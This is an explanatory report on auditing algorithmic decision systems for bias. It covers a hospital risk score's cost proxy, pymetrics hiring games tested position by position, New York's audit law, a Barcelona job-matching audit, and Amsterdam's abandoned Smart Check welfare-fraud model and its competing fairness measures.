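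### No neutral measure of need

Predicting illness instead of cost may not fully correct the score, because illness in the 2019 study mostly means diagnoses in a hospital's records, and a diagnosis also depends on access to care. Someone who never sees a doctor has no recorded conditions, however ill they are. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits a year than white patients (4.3 against 4.9) and almost twice as many emergency visits. If doctors missed more of Black patients' conditions than of white patients', the true gap in illness at equal scores was wider than 26%, and a model trained on diagnoses would still understate Black patients' need.

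Blood tests and blood pressure readings depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they exist only for people who were tested. People without insurance were not in the study. A simple count of conditions also gives arthritis the same weight as heart failure.

Even a perfect measure of illness would not show which patients benefit most from the programme. Someone with moderate diabetes might benefit more from regular calls by a nurse than someone close to death, although health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most. A hospital would need a comparison group to find out.

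In *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), Kusner and Loftus suggest that developers draw up a causal model, a diagram of what influences what. If the data on patients' needs lack any measure of access to care, developers should work out how access affects costs and how ethnicity affects access. This would have exposed the weakness of cost as a target. However, Kusner and Loftus acknowledge that several diagrams can fit the same data, so developers still need experiments and expert knowledge to choose between them.

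A hospital can act without first settling on one correct target. It can rank the same patients separately by avoidable cost, diagnoses and test results, and see whose rank depends on the measure. Choosing patients who rank high on every list is easy to justify, and doctors can look more closely at those who rank high on only one.

### Asking who chose the objective

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that audits often start too late, after an organisation has decided what its system should predict. They propose a "power test" of four questions for every audit of a consequential system:

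- Who defined the problem? The audit should name who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and which proxies they used.
- Who controls the system? This covers ownership of the data and the model, and whether the buyer can change supplier or shut the system down.
- Who receives the benefits and who bears the errors? The audit should count burdens that an organisation shifts onto others, such as the time patients spend on appeals.
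- Who can contest the decision? People should be able to reach a responsible person who can correct a mistake, and affected communities should have a say in the objective before launch.

Ragnedda and Ruiu would add these questions to existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews, without creating a new regulator. That makes the proposal easy to adopt, but the 2019 case suggests several practical difficulties.

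Asking who chose cost might not have yielded a useful answer, because the whole industry used it. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, and universities and public agencies built similar tools. The manufacturer could also have defended the choice with good arguments. Ragnedda and Ruiu believe their first question would have stopped people from treating the choice as a minor technical matter. They are probably right, but a company can document a choice carefully and still be wrong. Nobody could tell how much harm this choice did until researchers compared the scores with health records.

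Ragnedda and Ruiu want public-sector contracts to guarantee access to documentation and independent testing. A large hospital group might get the same terms, but a small clinic may have to accept what the supplier offers.

The right to contest a decision would have done little for the patients in this case, because someone whom the software ranks too low may never learn that the programme exists. Consulting patients before launch would help more, but the hospital would have to decide who represents them and what happens if they disagree with its finance department. An auditor can report that a hospital has put savings ahead of the sickest patients but usually cannot overrule it.

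The first question would be more useful if a hospital also asked the supplier for a test before buying a score. The supplier could rank a sample of the hospital's patients by two or three targets and report which patients in each group would gain or lose a place. Obermeyer and colleagues did much the same with records that the hospital in their study already held.

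## Hiring algorithms at 156 employers

A company that sells hiring software may screen applicants for hundreds of employers, so an auditor has to decide whether to examine all its recommendations together or one job at a time. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million applications screened by software from one company, pymetrics. Between December 2018 and December 2022, 3.4 million people submitted these applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Taken together, the software's recommendations pass the usual US test for racial disparities, but the recommendations for about one position in ten fail it for Black applicants.

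### From games to a recommendation

The pymetrics software does not read CVs. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. Their play becomes a recommendation in four steps:

1. An employer picks at least 50 people who already do the job, and they play the games.
2. pymetrics trains a model to tell these employees' play apart from that of random people in its database.
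3. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 becomes "recommend", and a lower one becomes "do not recommend".
4. The employer decides whom to interview.

On average, the software did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejected because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for staff to read.

The score measures how closely an applicant resembles an employer's current staff. Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, interviewed the researchers about how this could disadvantage some groups. Sarah Bana guesses that behaviour in the games stands in for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having players pop balloons, and someone living at the poverty line may approach risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. Bana adds that the employees used as examples may not be very diverse.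 The study has no causal evidence for either explanation.

In a study the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that it had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. A model can meet such a constraint on its developers' data and still have an adverse impact on actual applicants, which may have happened here.

### The four-fifths rule

The *impact ratio* compares a group's selection rate with that of the group that does best:

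r = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Under the *four-fifths rule* in US federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of *adverse impact*. It can prompt an investigation but does not prove illegal discrimination. A low ratio can also arise by chance when few people apply, so the difference must be statistically significant too. Bommasani and colleagues used this test:

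z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the group of interest, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant.

Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants:

0.525 / 0.583 = 0.90

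Asian applicants have a rate of 53.3%, which gives a ratio of 0.91. Both groups pass the test, and researchers at pymetrics also found this in an earlier analysis. But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately, and an invented example shows how much that can matter.

| Position | White applicants | Recommended | Black applicants | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 900 | 450 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
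| Warehouse | 100 | 60 (60%) | 900 | 540 (60%) |
| Both together | 1,000 | 510 (51%) | 1,000 | 570 (57%) |

In engineering, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60, and z is 3.8, so the position clearly fails. In the combined figures, Black applicants do better than white applicants because nine in ten of them applied to the warehouse, which recommends a larger share of both groups. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs. The table shows that pooling can hide a disparity even if no job favours Black applicants. In both cases, the warehouse's recommendations don't help Black applicants for the other job.

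### Position by position

Bommasani and colleagues tested each position with enough applicants who had stated their race:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Applications to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| People who applied to at least one | 36,921 (30.70%) | 105,118 (18.53%) |
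| Extra recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The 25.87% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to positions with adverse impact, including applications that the software recommended. Stanford HAI gives it as a share of applicants, but that share is 30.70%. The last row is a better measure of the harm, at about 7% of all applications from Black applicants and 4% of those from Asian applicants. Within the affected positions, the recommendation rate was on average about 29 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for the most selected group, and about 25 points lower for Asian applicants.

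Testing hundreds of positions will produce some failures by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the failures to 5%, or about four of the 82 positions. Without the correction, 136 positions would fail for Black applicants. The same tests found adverse impact against white applicants in only four of 877 positions, and against Hispanic applicants in six of 748, so chance is unlikely to explain much of the result.

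Even grouping similar jobs hides most of the adverse impact. Across 48 computing and mathematical positions, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but eight of them showed adverse impact. Of the named occupational groups, only architecture and engineering had an average below 0.8 for Black or Asian applicants.

The measured impact also depends on which groups are compared. Positions with adverse impact against women as a whole received 0.56% of women's applications. In a comparison of every combination of race and gender, positions with adverse impact against Black women received 43.84% of Black women's applications. Low ratios are more likely in this finer comparison because it measures each group against whichever of many combinations did best, but an audit by gender alone would still have missed nearly all of this disparity.

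Testing each position separately also has a drawback, because it can miss disparities in positions with few applicants. If the invented engineering job had attracted 90 white and ten Black applicants, with the same selection rates, z would be only 1.2 and the position would pass. In the real data, 974 of the 1,746 positions had too little information to test outcomes for Black applicants. An employer could also split one job into several small ones, none of which would have enough applicants to fail. A vendor could reduce both problems by publishing the whole spread of ratios alongside the number of positions that fail. If most small positions had ratios well below 0.8, that would be a warning even if no single result was significant.

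### Rejected by every employer

Bommasani and colleagues also examined *systemic rejection*, in which the software recommends an applicant for none of the positions they applied to. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of people who applied to ten.

Some people would be unlucky everywhere even if every decision were independent. If each position rejected 41.8% of its applicants regardless of what the others did, the share rejected by all four would be:

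0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03

That is 3%, and for ten positions it would be about 0.02%. The researchers calculated a more accurate baseline from the rejection rates of the positions people applied to. The observed rate was significantly higher than this baseline, no matter how many positions people had applied to.

This is partly because pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days. 42 of the models served more than one employer, so someone who applied within that time to two employers sharing a model would get the same score from both. But few applicants were scored by the same model at two employers. More often, different models gave similar weight to the same behaviour in the games.

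The 4% figure represents only about 21 people, because 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions. The figure for four positions represents roughly 3,600 people. Most applicants (84%) made only one application through pymetrics. The data also leave out jobs filled by human recruiters or through other companies' software, so the people counted in these figures may have found work elsewhere.

To see whether applying more widely would help, the researchers asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 models. All 939 people for whom they got results were recommended by at least 52 models. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers also simulated people applying to a random selection of jobs related to those they had chosen. Two jobs counted as related if at least one applicant had applied to both. An applicant would need 25 such applications to bring the risk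 of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

Whether the shared vendor causes the extra rejections is less certain. Some people are weaker candidates for many jobs, and independent recruiters who read applications carefully would often reject the same ones. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejection by every company was about as common as independent decisions would predict. But Kline and colleagues designed the CVs to be equally appealing apart from the characteristics they were studying. The fictitious applicants therefore differed much less in quality than real ones do, which would make their rejections look more independent whatever software the companies used. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect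 of a shared vendor from the effect of real differences between applicants.

A shared vendor is still a reason for concern. If the games misjudge someone, similar models can make the same mistake at one employer after another, whereas different recruiters may not all misjudge the same person.

No single employer's audit can detect that the software rejects someone everywhere, because an employer knows only how its own process treated an applicant. The vendor can link decisions across employers, and so can a regulator or researcher with access to the vendor's data. Bommasani and colleagues want agencies to use their investigative powers to obtain such data. Discrimination law may offer little help to the people rejected everywhere, since they may not share a race, sex or age.

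### Applicants who gave no race

About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, because some chose not to state it and some employers did not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues left these people out of the racial comparisons. They expect their totals to be too low as a result, because some affected applicants are not counted and some positions have too little data to test. If the missing applicants had the same racial make-up as the others and fared the same, the total of 11,513 lost recommendations for Black applicants would be about two and a half times as large.

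The ratios could be too high or too low, because people who state their race may apply for different jobs from those who don't, or play the games differently. Employers also have a perverse incentive not to ask about race, because an employer that never asks cannot fail the test.

The alternative is to infer race. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask taxpayers for their race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They used these probabilities to estimate audit rates in two ways.

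An invented example with two equally large groups of taxpayers shows how the estimates differ. In group A, each person has an 80% probability of being Black, and the IRS audits 1.2% of the group. In group B, the probability is 20% and the audit rate is 0.6%.

| Assumption | Audit rate, Black taxpayers | Audit rate, others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race makes no difference within a group | 1.08% | 0.72% | 1.5 |
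| Race explains the whole difference between the groups | 1.40% | 0.40% | 3.5 |

The upper row weights each person by their probability of being Black:

0.8 × 1.2% + 0.2 × 0.6% = 1.08%

The estimate in the lower row comes from a straight line drawn through the two groups' audit rates and extended to probabilities of 100% and 0%. The true gap lies between the two estimates if the IRS audits Black taxpayers at least as often as others with the same estimated probability, and if, among people of the same race, it audits those with a higher estimated probability at least as often as those with a lower one. Elzayn and colleagues checked these conditions against North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race.

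"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it did not use race to select returns. Much of the gap came from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. One likely reason was the choice of target, as with the hospital's risk score. Looking for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax tends to raise the audit rate of Black claimants.

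The range is wide, but even its lower end shows a large disparity, which an auditor would not find by leaving everyone out. The main risk is that the errors follow a pattern. Names and neighbourhoods identify Black people best in mostly Black areas, and often miss those with common surnames in mixed areas. If an auditor labelled everyone above some probability as Black, that group would mostly contain people from segregated neighbourhoods, whose experience may differ from that of other Black people. Using the probabilities directly reduces this problem, but the result still depends on the two conditions. A probability that works for group totals can also be badly wrong about one person, so it is unsuitable for decisions about individuals.

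Bommasani and colleagues could not have used this method, because their data contained no names. It would also suit hiring less well than tax, because many applicants lived outside the United States (London was the most common city), where US figures on names and neighbourhoods are little use. A vendor that holds names and addresses could still use it for US jobs and check the estimates against applicants who stated their race. The estimates would be more reliable if they were also accurate for employers that collected race from nearly everyone.

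### New York's audit law and the vendor's response

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year and to publish a summary. The city's guidance describes a vendor giving the auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge all the data. Audits under the law can therefore merge data across employers, which is the method that hid the disparities in this study.

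BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers the pymetrics platform's 2022 data, which overlap with the study. It gives selection rates of 50.7% for Black applicants and 55.4% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.915, and an overall "PASS". It leaves out 200,486 applicants of unknown race and gender. The company behind the platform ran the calculations, and BABL AI reviewed documents, interviewed staff and inspected samples of the data.

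That review seems to have missed a mistake. The audit's gender table lists 197,821 men, but its own breakdown by race and gender adds up to 237,416 men. The counts and selection rates make sense if the gender table swapped the rows for men and women. In that case men, not women, had the slightly lower selection rate. The difference is too small to change the verdict, but the apparent error is a reason to check a published pass before relying on it.

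In a later audit of data from 2024, Black applicants had the highest selection rate of the groups large enough to compare, 59.0% against 57.1% for white applicants. This could mean that the models improved, or that more Black applicants applied for jobs where the models recommend most people, as in the invented warehouse. Pooled figures can't distinguish between the two. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, which presents these results to employers, calls the tools "fair and unbiased", although the attached audit states that it does not certify the model as free of bias.

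Few such audits are made public. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) cites research on 391 employers in New York, only 5% of which had posted an audit report. Of the published audits, 96% reported passing ratios. Employers have discretion over whether the law covers their tools, so a missing report does not prove a violation.

Harver, which has owned pymetrics since 2022, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (2026). The company had voluntarily given the researchers its data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information but not veto the results. The agreement also let it start fixing any problems before publication and have those efforts described in the article, which describes none. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors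 from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

The employer may have more to lose than the vendor. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana warns that legal exposure lies with the hiring firm. Vendors may be exposed too. The same article describes a case in which a judge ruled that Workday, a large software vendor, can count as an employer under federal anti-discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, brought the case after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software. An employer that wants to protect itself can already ask a vendor for the results for its own positions.

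### What a recommendation leaves out

The study measured whom the software recommended, not who was hired. Some clients divide "recommend" into further grades, and their recruiters also use other information. A recruiter might correct a disparity among recommended applicants or make it worse. Applicants the software did not recommend probably had little chance of being hired, but the study did not follow them.

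Bommasani and colleagues also did not test *validity*, meaning whether people with high scores do the job better. Validity matters because under US law an employer can defend a test with adverse impact by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Challengers can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the same purpose. The researchers could not tell whether pymetrics had such an alternative. If the games predict performance well, employers and applicants face a conflict between accuracy and equal selection rates, but if they predict it poorly, applicants are rejected without employers getting better workers.

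Bana suggests that employers let a random subset of applicants through the first stage regardless of their score and see how they do. This would show how many good candidates the software rejects. It would take time, because employers have to interview and hire these people before judging their work, and a small employer might never have enough of them.

Many of the jobs may also fall outside US law. Only 16% of applicants reported living in the United States, and more than half gave no country. For jobs elsewhere, the four-fifths rule is a useful benchmark but has no legal force. Its future is also uncertain in the United States, where a 2025 executive order put liability for unintended discrimination under review.

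### Following applicants through each stage

An audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, shows what an evaluator can learn from following candidates further. Galdón-Clavell analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022. The agency's process has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
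3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform.
5. TalentClue returns matching profiles.
6. The analyst draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference is not statistically significant, so an audit of the overall result would find nothing wrong. Shortlisting rates show a different pattern:

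| Type of job | Women | Men | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

The gap therefore appears in the more secure and better-paid jobs. In jobs paying less than €15,000, women and men had almost the same chance. Women's profiles also went to vacancies with lower minimum salaries in 15 of 20 sectors, so differences between sectors can't fully explain the overall gap of €1,147 a year.

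Women's share of candidates changed between matching and shortlisting. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted. In health care, their share rose from 70.7% at the same stage. An audit of only the matching software would have missed both changes.

The largest exclusion may have happened before any selection. Galdón-Clavell compared the candidates with the city's workforce and found that the records included no one aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6% of that workforce. These people may never have registered, the searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

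Bommasani and colleagues knew what the pymetrics software recommended for each applicant but not what employers did next. In the Barcelona audit, Galdón-Clavell could follow candidates through more of the process but could not separate the effects of the software, the analysts and the candidates' own qualifications. TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age, but the agency does not record which filters they use. The audit data did not include candidates' skills or experience, and the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions. The reassuring figure for hires may therefore be less reliable than the figures for shortlists.

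The result also varied by year. In 2017, men's shortlisting rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher than women's, and by 2022 the gap was below 1.3 points. Over the same period, the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%, so the gap may have narrowed mainly because everyone's chances got worse. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to monitor them after release, but the deadline for these systems has moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Employers and agencies hold much of the information this monitoring needs, so it will be useful only if they record what they do with the tools' recommendations.

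## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

The city of Amsterdam built Smart Check, a machine-learning model, to choose which applications for social assistance its investigators should examine. The city tested the model for bias, corrected some of the bias it found, and in 2023 used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. In this pilot, the groups that the model wrongly flagged were different from those it had wrongly flagged in the first tests, and the city dropped it.

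Independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems are still relatively rare, as Galdón-Clavell notes in the Barcelona audit. Amsterdam gave journalists its code and documents. Privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the results. The journalists had to place some trust in the city, which could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures, but the test results largely agreed with its internal reports.

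### From application to investigation

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. National authorities had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts.

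Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applications and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much assistance has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

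Until then, a caseworker had read each application and passed on any that looked suspicious, about 7% of the total. Smart Check would take over this first selection. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes the procedure:

1. The model takes 15 pieces of information about an application, such as earlier benefits, income, assets and housing situation, and calculates a risk score.
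2. If the score is above 0.56, the application gets the label "investigation-worthy".
3. An enforcement officer checks whether it really deserves an investigation.
4. If so, another officer investigates, and a third employee decides on the benefit.

Staff could also refer applications that the model had passed.

The model was an *explainable boosting machine*. It learns a separate curve for each input, showing how much each value raises or lowers the risk, and adds up the results. Staff can see which facts produced a high score, but they can't tell from this whether the model learned from sound examples. The model did not use gender, nationality, age or postcode as inputs, but its designers knew that other inputs could act as proxies for them.

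The model learned from 3,400 past investigations which features of an application were associated with the label it was trained to predict, a finding that the application had deserved a closer look. The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation.

A wrong flag could harm an applicant even though it did not mean a rejection. Investigators can demand bank records, summon people to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be late during an investigation. More than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said this can mean that the city has "wrongly harassed people".

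### Bias removed, then reversed

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also checked its caseworkers' selections for bias, which organisations rarely do before they deploy a model.

| | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women; Dutch nationals |
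| First version of the model | Non-Dutch nationals (30% more often than Dutch); people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as often as Western); men (14% more often than women) |
| Reweighted model, test data | Almost no gap between Western and non-Western nationals; the gap for men remained |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women (22% more often than men); Dutch nationals |

To correct the first version, the city used *reweighting*, which makes some training examples count for more than others. Suppose past investigations found a problem in 40 of 100 cases involving Western nationals and 60 of 100 involving non-Western nationals. Weighting the 40 Western cases with a problem by 1.25 and the 60 without one by 0.83 makes each group count as about 50 cases. The two weights are swapped for the non-Western cases. Nationality then no longer predicts the label, so the model is less likely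 to treat inputs correlated with nationality as signs of risk. Reweighting does not correct any individual label, and Amsterdam applied it only to the gap between Western and non-Western nationals.

In the tests, the reweighting seemed to work. The reweighted model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot, the city said in the register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing procedure on almost all sensitive characteristics. This claim was about stored data, but it helped justify using the model on real applicants.

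The live pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023, although accounts differ on the exact months. The model flagged more people for investigation than intended, and its errors now fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals.

It is less clear whether the model found more real errors than caseworkers did. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations were barely more or less likely to turn up a problem than before. But openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing because it analysed the pilot's results and published its data and code, whereas the city's summary gives no figures.

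Neither account rests on a strong comparison. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old selection process during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications, but the Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. If caseworkers made no independent selection, the model can only be compared with an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different. There were also few errors to find. The council that represented benefit recipients put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%, which would be about 50 of the 1,600, so a handful of cases could decide which method looked better.

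In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The bias analysis had been inconclusive. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. The city council accepted the decision in April 2024.

### Why the correction did not last

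The excess of investigations is the easiest part to explain. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, because caseworkers had already picked them out as suspicious, but the model then had to score every applicant. Suppose that half of the training cases and 7% of live applications deserved investigation, and that nothing else differed. The odds that an application scoring 0.56 deserved it would then be:

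(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.10

A score of 0.56 therefore corresponds to a probability of about 9%, not 56%. The 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, but the true share would have to be far higher for 0.56 to be a sensible cut-off. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was probably too low and would have been easy to raise. A higher threshold might not have removed the new gaps between groups.

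One possible cause of those gaps is how caseworkers selected the training cases. Lighthouse Reports' figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants in the first version's test data were investigation-worthy. Non-Dutch applicants may have made more errors. But caseworkers wrongly investigated Dutch nationals more often, possibly because they sent them for investigation on weaker grounds. More of those investigations would then have found nothing, and a model trained on the results would underestimate how likely Dutch applicants were to be investigation-worthy. Reweighting can balance such a set of past cases, but the correction can go too far if the gap is smaller or reversed among all new applicants.

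The investigators' judgements are another possible cause. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports on an internal analysis at UWV, the national benefits agency, which found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. A model trained on such fines would learn the unit's pattern of fining along with any real differences in behaviour.

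Biased investigators can also distort the test of a model, because a flag counts as wrong only if they find nothing. If Amsterdam's investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, fewer of the flags on those applicants would count as wrong. Part of the measured bias against Dutch nationals would then come from investigators treating them more leniently. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the published error rates cannot rule it out.

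The gaps may also be partly due to chance. Lighthouse Reports gives no confidence interval for the 22% difference between women and men. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 40 men (5%) and 49 women (6.1%), the 95% interval would run from 18% fewer wrong flags among women to 84% more. With equal numbers of men and women, a 22% gap would be statistically significant only if the model had wrongly flagged about a fifth of all applicants. Smaller groups, such as women with a non-Western nationality, would have wider intervals.

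The evidence therefore supports the low threshold as the reason for the extra investigations, but it does not show why the gaps reversed. Overcorrection, a change in applicants, biased labels and chance could each have contributed, so the city's description of the result as "inconclusive" is more accurate than a firm statement that the model discriminated against women. The city gave Lighthouse Reports results for both versions of the model on all three sets of data, including the pilot's. If those results show that only the reweighted version was harder on Dutch nationals in the pilot, the correction would be the likely cause.

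### Which mistakes should be equal?

The tests also depended on how the city defined fairness, as an invented example with two groups shows. In each group, the model catches 60% of the applications that contain real errors and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real errors | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Errors caught | 60 | 120 |
| Correct applications flagged | 90 | 80 |
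| All flags | 150 | 200 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 60% | 40% |

An applicant who has done nothing wrong faces the same risk in both groups, because the false positive rate is 10% in each. But a flag on someone in group A is wrong 60% of the time, compared with 40% in group B. This second measure is the *false discovery rate*. The difference comes entirely from the *base rate*, the share of applications with real errors:

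F / (1 − F) = (a / c) × (1 − p) / p

Here F is the false discovery rate, a is the false positive rate, c is the share of real errors caught, and p is the base rate of errors. If two groups have the same a and c but different p, F must also differ, unless the model never flags a correct application.

A city could equalise just the false positive rate and the false discovery rate, but only by overlooking more of the errors in one group. In the example, it would have to catch about 53 of group B's 200 errors instead of 120. Flags would then be wrong 60% of the time in both groups.

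In Amsterdam, reweighting narrowed the gap in false positives but widened the gap in false discovery rates. Lighthouse Reports compares the problem to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. This trade-off is not mathematically inevitable, since a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once.

The first version of Smart Check already looked different depending on the measure:

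| Measure | Dutch nationals | Non-Dutch nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share (wrong flags among all applicants) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model's results were worse for non-Dutch nationals on the first three measures, but on the fourth, a larger share of the flags on Dutch nationals were wrong.

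Amsterdam chose to equalise the *false positive share* because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It argued that the false discovery rate reflects a model's efficiency more than its impact on vulnerable groups. This reasoning fits the harm well, but the false positive rate, which covers only people who should have been left alone, would have fitted it better. In the table, the false positive share is 29% higher for non-Dutch nationals, while the false positive rate is 70% higher. The gap in the share is smaller because a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch applicants in these data counted as innocent. If the city had made the shares exactly equal, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have been about 30% more likely to be flagged than an innocent Dutch one. The two measures are nearly equal when few applications contain errors, as in a live system, but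 the city relied on the test data to approve the pilot.

The case for the false discovery rate is that a flag should mean the same thing whoever receives it. Obermeyer and colleagues used a similar standard for the hospital risk score, where equal scores were supposed to mean equal need. This standard suits decisions about who gets help better than decisions about who has to undergo an investigation, because it leaves out the innocent people the system never flags.

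Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, instead compare how often a system flags each group, much as the four-fifths rule compares selection rates in hiring. They chose this measure because European law treats a neutral rule as indirect discrimination if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. They audited a simple scoring rule that the Dutch student-finance agency used from 2012 to 2023 to look for improperly awarded grants. It gave higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents.

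Comparing flag rates also has a practical advantage, because it doesn't depend on investigators' verdicts. An auditor who distrusts those verdicts has good reason to start there. But a higher flag rate for one group could mean either that the system wrongly singles out that group or that it correctly finds more errors there. To judge the size of any injustice, the auditor would also need reliable evidence of who had made errors.

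### Groups that nobody tested

Reweighting to reduce bias on one characteristic can increase it on another. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the gap grew after the correction for nationality. A city spokesperson confirmed that Amsterdam's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned it that the model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

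Holstege and colleagues offer a way to search for such groups without listing them in advance or knowing anyone's background. Their software starts with everyone in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the chosen bias measure varies most. It then tests on data it has set aside whether the most extreme cluster really differs from everyone else. In the student-grant audit, the cluster with the most high-risk labels contained more vocational students and more people living close to their parents. This matched the disadvantage for students with a non-European migration background found in separate government statistics. Auditors still have to decide whether a cluster corresponds to a group the law protects. With only 1,600 applications, the method could probably detect only large differences.

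### The council that said stop

Amsterdam also consulted the people Smart Check would affect. Its Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 and held two more meetings. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. By most accounts, the pilot started more than a year later.

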